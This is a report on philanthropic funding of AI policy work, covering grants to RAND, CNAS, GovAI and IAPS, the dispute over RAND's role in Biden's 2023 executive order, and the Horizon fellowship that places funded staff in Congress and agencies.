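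It also cites two earlier estimates, which show how much methods can differ. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism community spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The 80,000 Hours figure is smaller than CSET's grant alone, so it cannot include the whole grant.

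The overview puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety giving at about $30 million in 2023 and about $53 million in total since 2019. If both figures are right, more than half of the total came in 2023. Some of the jump came from including Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. The 2025 figure covers all AI work and is the midpoint between a low count of $28.2 million and a high count of $30.6 million. It is based on a reading of the websites of 89 recipients, some of which work on more than one cause. The fund recommended about $1.8 million in total for GovAI and RAND's policy centre, which clearly work on governance. That is roughly 6% of the AI money, but the governance share was probably higher, since other recipients also work on policy.

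Coefficient Giving's totals for 2024 to 2026 are the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret, because they could include all, some or almost none of its governance grants. They cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", a phrase that does not mention governance. Training for policy careers might count as fieldbuilding, and chip research might count as security, but a grant to a think tank for policy research fits none of the three well. Coefficient Giving may have meant the phrase loosely, though, since it uses Epoch's renewal as an example of its expansion and, in the same post, welcomes a new head of AI policy work in Washington.

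Joining these totals to the overview's $46 million for 2023 would also be misleading, because it would suggest that Open Philanthropy's AI giving more than tripled in a single year. At least some of the jump may come from a wider definition. By coincidence, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also gives a figure of $46 million, but it covers only technical safety grants in 2024.

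### Growth in dollars and in share

According to the chief executive's letter, technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If the wider totals for those years include these sums, the split is as follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wider AI total | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |
| Technical safety | $46 million | $157 million | 241% |
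| Everything else | $122 million | $194 million | 59% |
| Everything else, as a share of the total | 73% | 55% | |

If these totals include governance, it falls under "everything else", along with security and fieldbuilding. That category grew by 59%, but governance would have had to grow by 109% to keep its share of the total. That could have happened if the rest of the category grew by less than 59%, but the simpler reading is that governance lost share to technical research in 2025. If the totals leave governance out, they can't show whether its share rose or fell.

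Governance could still have grown as a share of Coefficient Giving's total grantmaking. The organisation's giving across all causes grew by a little over 50% in 2025, about half as fast as the wider AI total. If governance grants had grown by 60%, for example, they would have become a smaller share of the AI budget but a slightly larger share of all giving.

The individual grants are better evidence of growth in dollars since ChatGPT. At the end of 2022, recent grants to CNAS, the Wilson Center and Carnegie totaled about $3 million a year. In late 2025, grants to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, CNAS and GovAI totaled about $12 million a year, assuming that CNAS's renewal began when its earlier grant ended and that GovAI's grants covered one year.

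This result could reverse depending on when CSET spent its grants. If CSET spent its money evenly through 2025, the two sums become $17.6 million and $26.5 million, an increase of about half. If it spent each grant over the stated term, they become about $27 million and $12 million, a large fall. The first assumption fits better with the report that CSET had enough money through 2025. The 2025 list also omits known money, such as any part of RAND's $6 million gift spent that year. But both lists are incomplete, and Open Philanthropy also supported GovAI before 2022, so the comparison is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

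Governance funding probably grew in dollars after 2022, but its share of Coefficient Giving's AI grants probably fell in 2025. Its share before 2024 is unknown because there is no governance total to compare with the overview's figures. Yearly totals from Coefficient Giving's governance team would largely show how governance funding changed at the largest funder, but not among private donors.

The figures for 2026 are even less certain. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By the time of the later post, Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Much of this money will reach recipients after 2026. Epoch's renewal lasts three years, and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to receive more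 than $70 million over two years.

The largest grants that Coefficient Giving has named are also mostly for technical work. Besides Redwood's, they include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million towards an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together with Epoch's renewal, these grants come to about $308 million, and 78% of that is for technical work even if all of Epoch's money counts as governance. Coefficient Giving chose these grants as examples, so they may not represent the rest of the year's grants, but they show that AI giving could nearly triple in 2026 with only a modest part of the increase going to governance.

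## Grants to think tanks and policy institutes

After ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy funded established think tanks, such as RAND and CNAS, to build up AI teams alongside their older work on defence and other subjects. It also funded the growth of specialist institutes that work almost entirely on AI, such as GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

### What a grant pays for

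Most of the grant money pays for staff. Open Philanthropy's January 2024 grant to IAPS, for instance, was for salaries and other operating costs, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024).

The FTX Future Fund's grant to the Federation of American Scientists covered two people for three years, which came to about $167,000 per person per year. At that rate, CNAS's latest grant would support about 17 people and IAPS's about 35, while Carnegie's 2022 grant for Matt Sheehan's project would support fewer than two. The actual numbers could be quite different, since senior staff cost more than assistants and institutes also pay for offices and events.

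These people write reports, brief officials and testify to legislatures. In June 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and Dewey Murdick of CSET testified at a hearing on AI, along with a venture capitalist and the head of the AI company Hugging Face (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). At least two of the witnesses led institutions that Open Philanthropy funded. But committees choose their own witnesses, and both institutions had the kind of expertise that Congress was looking for.

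A standing team is most useful when an official needs help within days. Commissioning a report takes months, and an institute can rarely hire a specialist before the next draft of a bill. An institute that already employs someone who understands how companies train large models can comment on the draft the same week. The funder has to pay for the team without knowing what officials will ask for.

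### General support and project money

A project grant gives the funder a say in the research question. In September 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on military AI, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* (2021). Experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe were to study confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid misunderstandings that could lead to conflict. Open Philanthropy also gave CNAS $116,744 for Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security. If Open Philanthropy disliked the results, it could decline to fund more work, and CNAS would lose one small project.

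Funders who give general support give up control over what an institute studies, but the institute can become more dependent on them. A large grant may allow it to employ thirty-five people instead of ten, and losing that grant could mean layoffs. Staff who know this may avoid conclusions that would annoy the funder, even if the funder never asks them to. An institute with many small project grants has less freedom to choose its work, but losing any one donor would do it less harm.

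CNAS's two large grants combine features of both. CNAS must spend them on AI policy and governance, but it can choose the questions.

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, has even more freedom, because Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND are for him to spend at his discretion. In explaining the April 2023 gift, Open Philanthropy cited his earlier work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, 2023). It was largely relying on his judgment, as it had when it launched CSET with him as director.

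### RAND and CNAS

RAND received far more than the other three. Matheny put the April 2023 gift of $5.5 million into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers needed. RAND received another $10.5 million in October 2023. He divided it among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).

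Later gifts were smaller. RAND received $2.5 million in April 2024 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, 2024) and another $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, 2025). Between those dates, it received the $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, which Open Philanthropy describes as following a July 2024 gift. The July gift was probably the $5 million that Open Philanthropy lists separately. The six gifts total $32 million, half of it from 2023.

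Not all of this money paid for work on AI. Open Philanthropy counts the gifts as part of its work on AI risk, but most of them have "emerging technology" in their titles, and a graduate school and a China centre can spend money on many other things. The $6 million for the technology centre is easier to connect with AI policy. Jaan Tallinn also gave that centre roughly $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of which only $22,000 depended on matching money from other donors, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

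RAND has since moved further into technical questions. It runs a joint project to develop ways of testing advanced AI models before release. Its partner, METR, is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help. RAND's *Canary* describes the project as combining RAND's policy research with METR's technical expertise. A small institute would find it harder to offer both.

Support for CNAS grew more steadily, from about $67,000 a year for the 2021 working group to $2.8 million a year under the latest grant. The early projects let Open Philanthropy learn cheaply how CNAS worked before promising it millions.

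### GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

GovAI does research and helps people start careers in AI governance. Open Philanthropy lists ten entries for it from 2020 to February 2025, worth about $13 million in total. Grants made from May 2023 onwards account for $9.9 million of this.

Open Philanthropy's support then stayed fairly level, with grants of $3 million in 2023, $3.5 million in 2024 and $3.4 million in February 2025. Open Philanthropy revised the 2023 figure in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023), so the original promise may have been smaller or larger. One of the 2024 grants, for $400,000, covered two years, according to Open Philanthropy (2024).

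IAPS is newer and grew faster. The journalist Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that it began publishing in September 2023. Its money came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, and that research programme helped pay for IAPS.

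The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance (rules about the chips and data centres that AI needs). Open Philanthropy gave it about $3 million in January 2024 and another $828,049 that April, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* (2024). If those two grants covered the 15 months before the next one, Open Philanthropy's support rose from about $3.1 million a year to $5.8 million.

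| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated term | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | None | Training programme and research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | None | Training, research fund, graduate school and China centre |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | None | Training programme and research fund |
| RAND | Probably July 2024 | $5 million | None | At the president's discretion |
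| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | None | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | None | Same four uses as in October 2023 |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.15 million | Three years | AI policy and governance |
| CNAS | Renewal of the 2022 grant | $8.32 million | Three years | AI policy and governance |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3 million | None | General support |
| GovAI | 2024 | $2.5 million | None | General support |
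| GovAI | November 2024 | $1 million in two grants | Two years for $400,000 of it | General support |
| GovAI | February 2025 | $3.44 million | None | General support, with $0.44 million for building the field |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3.01 million | None | Salaries and operating costs |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $0.83 million | None | Salaries and operating costs |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11.51 million | Two years | General support |

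Open Philanthropy gave GovAI and IAPS a combined at least $3 million in governance grants in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, and it also funded RAND.

Officials already knew established institutes such as RAND and CNAS, and a report from either can reach people who would ignore a new group. But both also work on many other subjects and could turn to those if a donor stopped funding their AI work. RAND, for example, also does contract research for the Department of Homeland Security. An institute that specializes in AI keeps working on it when public attention moves on, provided someone still pays. But it has fewer other sources of income, so its independence from its main donor is less assured.

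### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development and use of AI. Much of the later argument about RAND concerned section 4, on safety and security. That section applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that someone could also use to threaten national security. Developers had to tell the government who held a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

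Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report it and its total computing power. The Commerce Department was to define which models and clusters the rules covered. Until then, the amount of computing power determined who had to report, according to a table by the law firm Brownstein. The order also added record-keeping requirements about foreign customers who rent computing power from American companies, as Biden explained to Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

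That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). By his account, Politico found that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. According to VentureBeat, Politico named the scientist as Jeff Alstott and put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND that year at more than $15 million.

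Alstott had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and Cruz wrote that all six were in the order Biden signed six weeks later. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order or advised the government about it.

Cruz and RAND disagreed about how much RAND had contributed to Biden's executive order. Cruz wrote that Matheny, days before Biden signed the order, had acknowledged RAND's assistance. A RAND spokesperson later described the assistance as initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play it down.

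In its published reasons for the two 2023 gifts, Open Philanthropy discussed training, research and Matheny's record but did not mention the order. Those reasons don't establish what its staff expected him to do, or whether they knew the order was being drafted when they recommended the second gift.

The claim that this money changed the order depends on four separate points, and the evidence for them is uneven:

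- **Open Philanthropy paid RAND before Biden signed the order.** The funder's own records confirm this for the $5.5 million gift in April. The other $10.5 million came in the same month as the order, probably too late to pay for much of the drafting.
- **RAND advised the White House and supplied text.** RAND acknowledged the advice, and Politico reported the drafts.
- **The White House used RAND's text.** The overlap with Alstott's six recommendations suggests that it may have. But Cruz did not set out which provisions matched which recommendations, and by September RAND's staff may already have been discussing the draft with officials. The testimony could then have reflected the White House's ideas as well as RAND's.
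- **The order would have been different without the money.** Nobody has published evidence of this. Matheny had held senior technology posts in Biden's White House until June 2022, so he knew the people there and could have offered RAND's help without a new donor.

It is also unclear whether the April gift paid anyone who worked on the order. Matheny used it for training and research, and Alstott could have been paid from another budget. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million for the centre that Alstott had directed in 2023, but that was well after Biden signed the order.

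Whatever RAND contributed to President Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could do this and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws.

In June 2026, however, Trump issued his own order on advanced AI models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). His administration had rejected Biden's approach, so its change of course makes it more plausible that Biden would have issued some kind of order without RAND. It doesn't show that he would have chosen the same reporting rules. The two orders are also not closely comparable, because AI had changed a great deal by then and Anthropic was restricting its model Mythos to selected partners.

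### The dispute over donor influence

Cruz's main charge was that the donors and the AI companies shared a financial interest. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition and that RAND had close ties to them. Anthropic had announced in September 2023 that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees the company. Tasha McCauley, who had recently left OpenAI's board, was an adjunct scientist at RAND.

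Moskovitz did have money in Anthropic, which created a real conflict of interest. But Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", since most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The rules also fit his theory poorly. They would have applied to Anthropic's own large models, and their computing-power threshold would have exempted most small developers. Still, a growing rival that crossed the threshold might have found the paperwork harder to manage than Anthropic would.

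The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money at the time, and Moskovitz had joined Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep.

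Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Because of the reimbursements, taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy ultimately paid for his time in government. Anthropic's support for the controls in 2025 is poor evidence of why Buchanan favoured them years earlier. People can support limits on chip exports because they fear losing control of AI or want to stay ahead of China, whether or not they have a stake in an AI company.

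Matsakis made a different criticism, which does not depend on anyone having a financial motive. In October 2023 she found that several well-funded AI think tanks had recently appeared in Washington, most of them with links to effective altruism. She wrote that they might disagree on specifics but shared a concern about AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. She thought there were good arguments against making that the main focus of AI policy and urged lawmakers to hear from people outside this circle.

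Open Philanthropy could answer that its grants leave recipients free to reach their own conclusions. General support and gifts to be spent at Matheny's discretion do not commit anyone to a particular finding, and Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the organisation had often funded people who disagreed with each other. RAND's wider work supports this to some extent, because donors who worry about human extinction clearly did not set all of its agenda. Cruz also complained about RAND's research on misinformation, and the Department of Homeland Security had awarded it contracts on that subject in 2021 and 2022, before Open Philanthropy's gifts.

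But editorial freedom is a better defence against Cruz's charge than against Matsakis's. A donor who never edits a paper can still shape the debate by choosing which researchers can afford to work in Washington. The Washington Examiner similarly noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Neither the donor nor the researcher has to compromise, but officials may hear from ten people who worry about the loss of control for every one who worries about, say, discrimination by AI systems.

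Disagreement among recipients helps only if it goes beyond details. One recipient may want licences for large models and another may prefer voluntary testing, but both may still agree that catastrophic risk deserves most of the attention. Their advice may also be less independent than it looks. An unnamed source told Matsakis that IAPS had been coordinating with CNAS, and neither institute responded to her questions. If that is right, an official who hears the same proposal from both should not count it as two opinions.

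The new groups also had donors other than Open Philanthropy. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur, told Matsakis that he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which by then had met with about two dozen lawmakers, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Outsiders could not check those donors for conflicts of interest, whereas critics could trace Open Philanthropy's money because it published its grants.

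### What evidence would settle it

Dated drafts showing who wrote what would be the most useful evidence of RAND's influence on the executive order. If a White House draft already contained the reporting rules before RAND became involved, RAND probably affected only their wording. If the rules first appeared in a RAND draft and survived with few changes, RAND's influence was much greater. A full answer to Cruz's questions would help, but RAND's records alone could not show what officials had planned or what other advisers had sent them.

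Linking RAND's influence on the order to Open Philanthropy would also require RAND's internal budgets, which could show whether the April 2023 gift paid the people who did the drafting or freed other money to pay them. If it did neither, RAND may have changed the order without the gift making any difference.

Settling the broader dispute requires comparisons over time. A researcher could compare what staff at RAND, CNAS and other institutes recommended before their grants with what the same people recommended afterwards. If their views stayed the same but they published more and met more officials, the money amplified opinions they already held. The evidence for Cruz's suspicion would be much stronger if their views moved towards the donor's while those of similar researchers without such grants did not.

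Matsakis's criticism would be much weaker if Open Philanthropy regularly funded institutes that doubted catastrophic risk, or renewed grants after recipients had argued against a policy its own staff favoured. A list of successful grants can show some of these cases. But assessing the criticism also requires knowing how many critics applied and were refused, or never applied because they expected refusal, and the list doesn't include them.

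## Fellowships that place people in government

Existential-risk funders have paid for specialists to work inside government offices, mostly through placement fellowships. These programmes recruit people with technical knowledge, teach them how government works, help them find a temporary post in a legislature, agency or think tank, and usually pay their salaries. The host gets a full-time staff member at little or no cost and decides what that person works on.

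Placement fellows take instructions from the official they work for, but someone else pays them, and most of the controversy about them concerns this arrangement. Research fellows, by contrast, are paid to study a question. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that each of GovAI's summer fellows in Washington carried out a research project with an expert supervisor between June and August 2026. In a secondment, a company lends the government an employee, who normally returns to the company afterwards. A lobbyist tries to persuade officials on a client's behalf.

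The main programme of this kind in AI policy belongs to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington.

### How the Horizon fellowship works

Horizon's fellowship began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort. The cohort had 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity policy, so the grant came to about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the programme. Some of the money went directly to fellows and some to their hosts.

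Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, had helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. He met many people there who understood the technology but had never worked in policy, and hiring them was risky. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Open Philanthropy hosted the project for its first cycle because Zwetsloot had no non-profit of his own. Horizon then became a separate organisation and took over paying the fellows.

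Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort. Candidates answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. They need knowledge of a technology but no policy experience. Those with less than three years of work experience and no doctorate usually enter as junior fellows, whom Horizon sends only to think tanks. A new senior level is for people with at least 12 years of experience.

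From January to March the fellows train part-time and online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. In April and May they look for a post. Each fellow chooses which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps with interview preparation. Nearly all fellows find a post, and most get more than one offer.

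Placements last six months for junior fellows and a year for the rest, and can be renewed once. Horizon pays base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. It adds $17,000 for benefits and $3,000 for professional development. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

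During the placement, the host supervises and directs all the fellow's work. The tasks depend on the host. In a think tank, an experienced fellow may lead a research project or brief policymakers, while a junior fellow is more likely to help with other people's research and organise events, according to Coefficient Giving. In Congress, a fellow may help draft a bill.

Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. "Policy" can include think tanks, so the figure does not show how many joined the government. Some did, including a fellow hired by the Senate Commerce Committee.

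### Cohorts and money since 2022

By January 2026, Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows and was training another 35, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Excluding the first cohort of 15, Horizon placed at least 65 fellows from 2023 to 2025, which averaged about 22 a year. Cohorts therefore grew by roughly half after the first year and by more than half again in 2026.

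Horizon still reported a 100% placement rate, so demand from host offices had kept pace with its growth. According to the advertisement, the biggest obstacle to further growth was staff capacity, not money.

The Washington Examiner reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, but Cause IQ, which compiles non-profits' tax filings, shows only $3.9 million in contributions for that year. Horizon may have recorded a multi-year pledge in a different year. Its expenses rose from $4.2 million in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. At the 2027 rates, pay and stipends for 35 ordinary fellows over a full year would come to about $5.3 million, roughly Horizon's total spending in 2024.

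The largest gifts to Horizon that Grantable lists for 2024 are $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend gifts, and the filings list the fund manager instead of the donor. Horizon also received $75,000 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation that year. It now has donors besides Open Philanthropy, but outsiders can't tell how many of the larger ones share Open Philanthropy's concerns.

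Horizon has also started programmes besides its year-long placements. Its Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, offers remote training and grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to move into AI policy. The first two cohorts had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in grants. Horizon planned to raise total grants to at least $1 million a year. In 2026 it advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

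### Older programmes and public alternatives

Private money paid for experts in Congress long before Horizon. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide, founded TechCongress after struggling to find experts when technology questions came up. He modelled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fellowships for health professionals. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress has placed 140 people. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 cohort, who advise on subjects from AI and export controls to energy. Other fellows work on health and education. The American Political Science Association's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) includes placements with the Senate Finance Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

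TechCongress places people only in Congress, while Horizon also places them in agencies and think tanks. Moore says that two thirds of TechCongress alumni move into public service or non-profit organisations. Horizon's figure is 90%, but the two programmes count different things. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon has also given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs another large fellowship.

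Britain has done some of the same work through public programmes. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs year-long fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that the government has also exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can hire specialists directly.

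### The Politico investigation

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were preparing AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two important committees.

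One critic in the article, Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy. Another, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would regulate AI once and then lose interest, so anything it left out would remain unregulated.

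The other complaint was about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. Besides Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, Politico noted that Muehlhauser sat on the company's board and that Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Raji expected licensing to entrench such companies, because few others could meet the requirements.

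Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or steer fellows towards particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when it hosted the programme. He denied any financial motive and said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers.

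The denial about screening is weaker for the first cohort than for later ones. In a question-and-answer session for applicants, *AMA The New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited to support fellows who share OP's focus" on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. Politico found similar wording in a document from August 2022, which also said that candidates did not have to share any particular worldview. The wording was no longer on Horizon's website by October 2023. This preference for fellows interested in long-term effects could have shaped who applied, though such an interest is not the same as a belief that AI may kill everyone.

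The host offices gave mixed answers. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Young's said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply. Offices have an obvious reason to play down a fellow's influence, but by these accounts the fellows as a group also worked on subjects other than extinction.

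A few days later, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) presented the fellowships as a way for Silicon Valley to influence the government from the inside. It also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 24 times the grant for Horizon's first cohort, but the ratio is a poor measure of influence per dollar because fellows work in the offices where staff discuss bills, while lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

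### Criticism from the right in 2025

The next attack, over chips and China, came from a conservative outlet, the Washington Examiner. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, and that Horizon's own profiles described two fellows who had worked on such limits. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both then received offers to stay in government.

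Its main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While a Horizon fellow worked in Banks's office, his office and that of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before foreign ones. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

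Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that hosts decide what fellows do. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that some fellows were sceptical of export controls or effective altruism, and the newspaper acknowledged that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. By its count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios, who has advised President Trump on technology in both his terms, as a Horizon board member.

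These facts make it hard to call Horizon partisan. They do less to rebut the charge that it promotes its donors' priorities, because people in both parties worry about AI and China, and a donor who wanted lasting rules would have good reason to place fellows with both.

### Whether a fellow has changed a bill

Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified a clause that a Horizon fellow wrote. Politico's evidence was a list of placements, Open Philanthropy's statement on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation", and photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI. The Washington Examiner's evidence was the order of events in Banks's office. This evidence shows that fellows had the opportunity to influence legislation, but not that they changed a bill.

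Fellows from similar programmes affect what Congress writes. Roll Call reported that Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow in the office of the Speaker of the House, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, and that Lars Erik Schonander helped the Senate Small Business Committee with proposals to renew a research programme. At least one Horizon fellow has probably done the same. Horizon's point that hosts direct the work doesn't rule out this influence, because a senator can decide to write a bill on chips and still rely on the one person in the office who understands chips to say what it should contain.

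Dated drafts of a bill could show whether a fellow changed it, just as drafts of the executive order could show whether RAND changed that. More evidence would be needed to show that the donor got what it wanted, because the fellow might have weakened a rule that the donor favoured.

Banks's bill shows why the order of events is poor evidence. He may have wanted a fellow because he already planned to work on chips. The Washington Examiner itself pointed out that many national security hawks favour export controls without any help from effective altruists. Its article also did not report that Warren, who shared Banks's concern about Nvidia, had a Horizon fellow.

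Horizon's matching process offers a better comparison. Most fellows receive several offers, so some offices make offers but don't get a fellow. Those offices presumably had a similar interest in the subject, so a researcher could compare their bills, letters and hearing questions with those of offices that got a fellow. If the offices with fellows shifted towards catastrophic risk or export controls and the others did not, that would be evidence for the critics' view. Horizon could supply the list of offers. But with only about 15 congressional placements by late 2025, the study could detect only a large effect.

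Testing the claim that fellows pushed aside bias and privacy requires looking at how they spent their time. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had audited AI tools for equity, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and helped to run a federal programme for free Covid tests. He chose these examples for a journalist, so they may not be typical. A full list of each fellow's projects would be better evidence than Horizon's examples or the donor's beliefs.

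### Who should pay for expertise in Congress

Both sides agree that Congress has too few people who understand AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has also hosted Horizon fellows, told Transformer that congressional aides often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". In June 2026 two House members released a draft law on advanced AI of nearly 270 pages. Aides who can't assess such a text need outside help, which AI companies are eager to provide. Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. Many of the people who know the technology best work for these companies, at salaries Congress can't match.

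Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of advice. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports under a board with equal numbers from each party. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the office.

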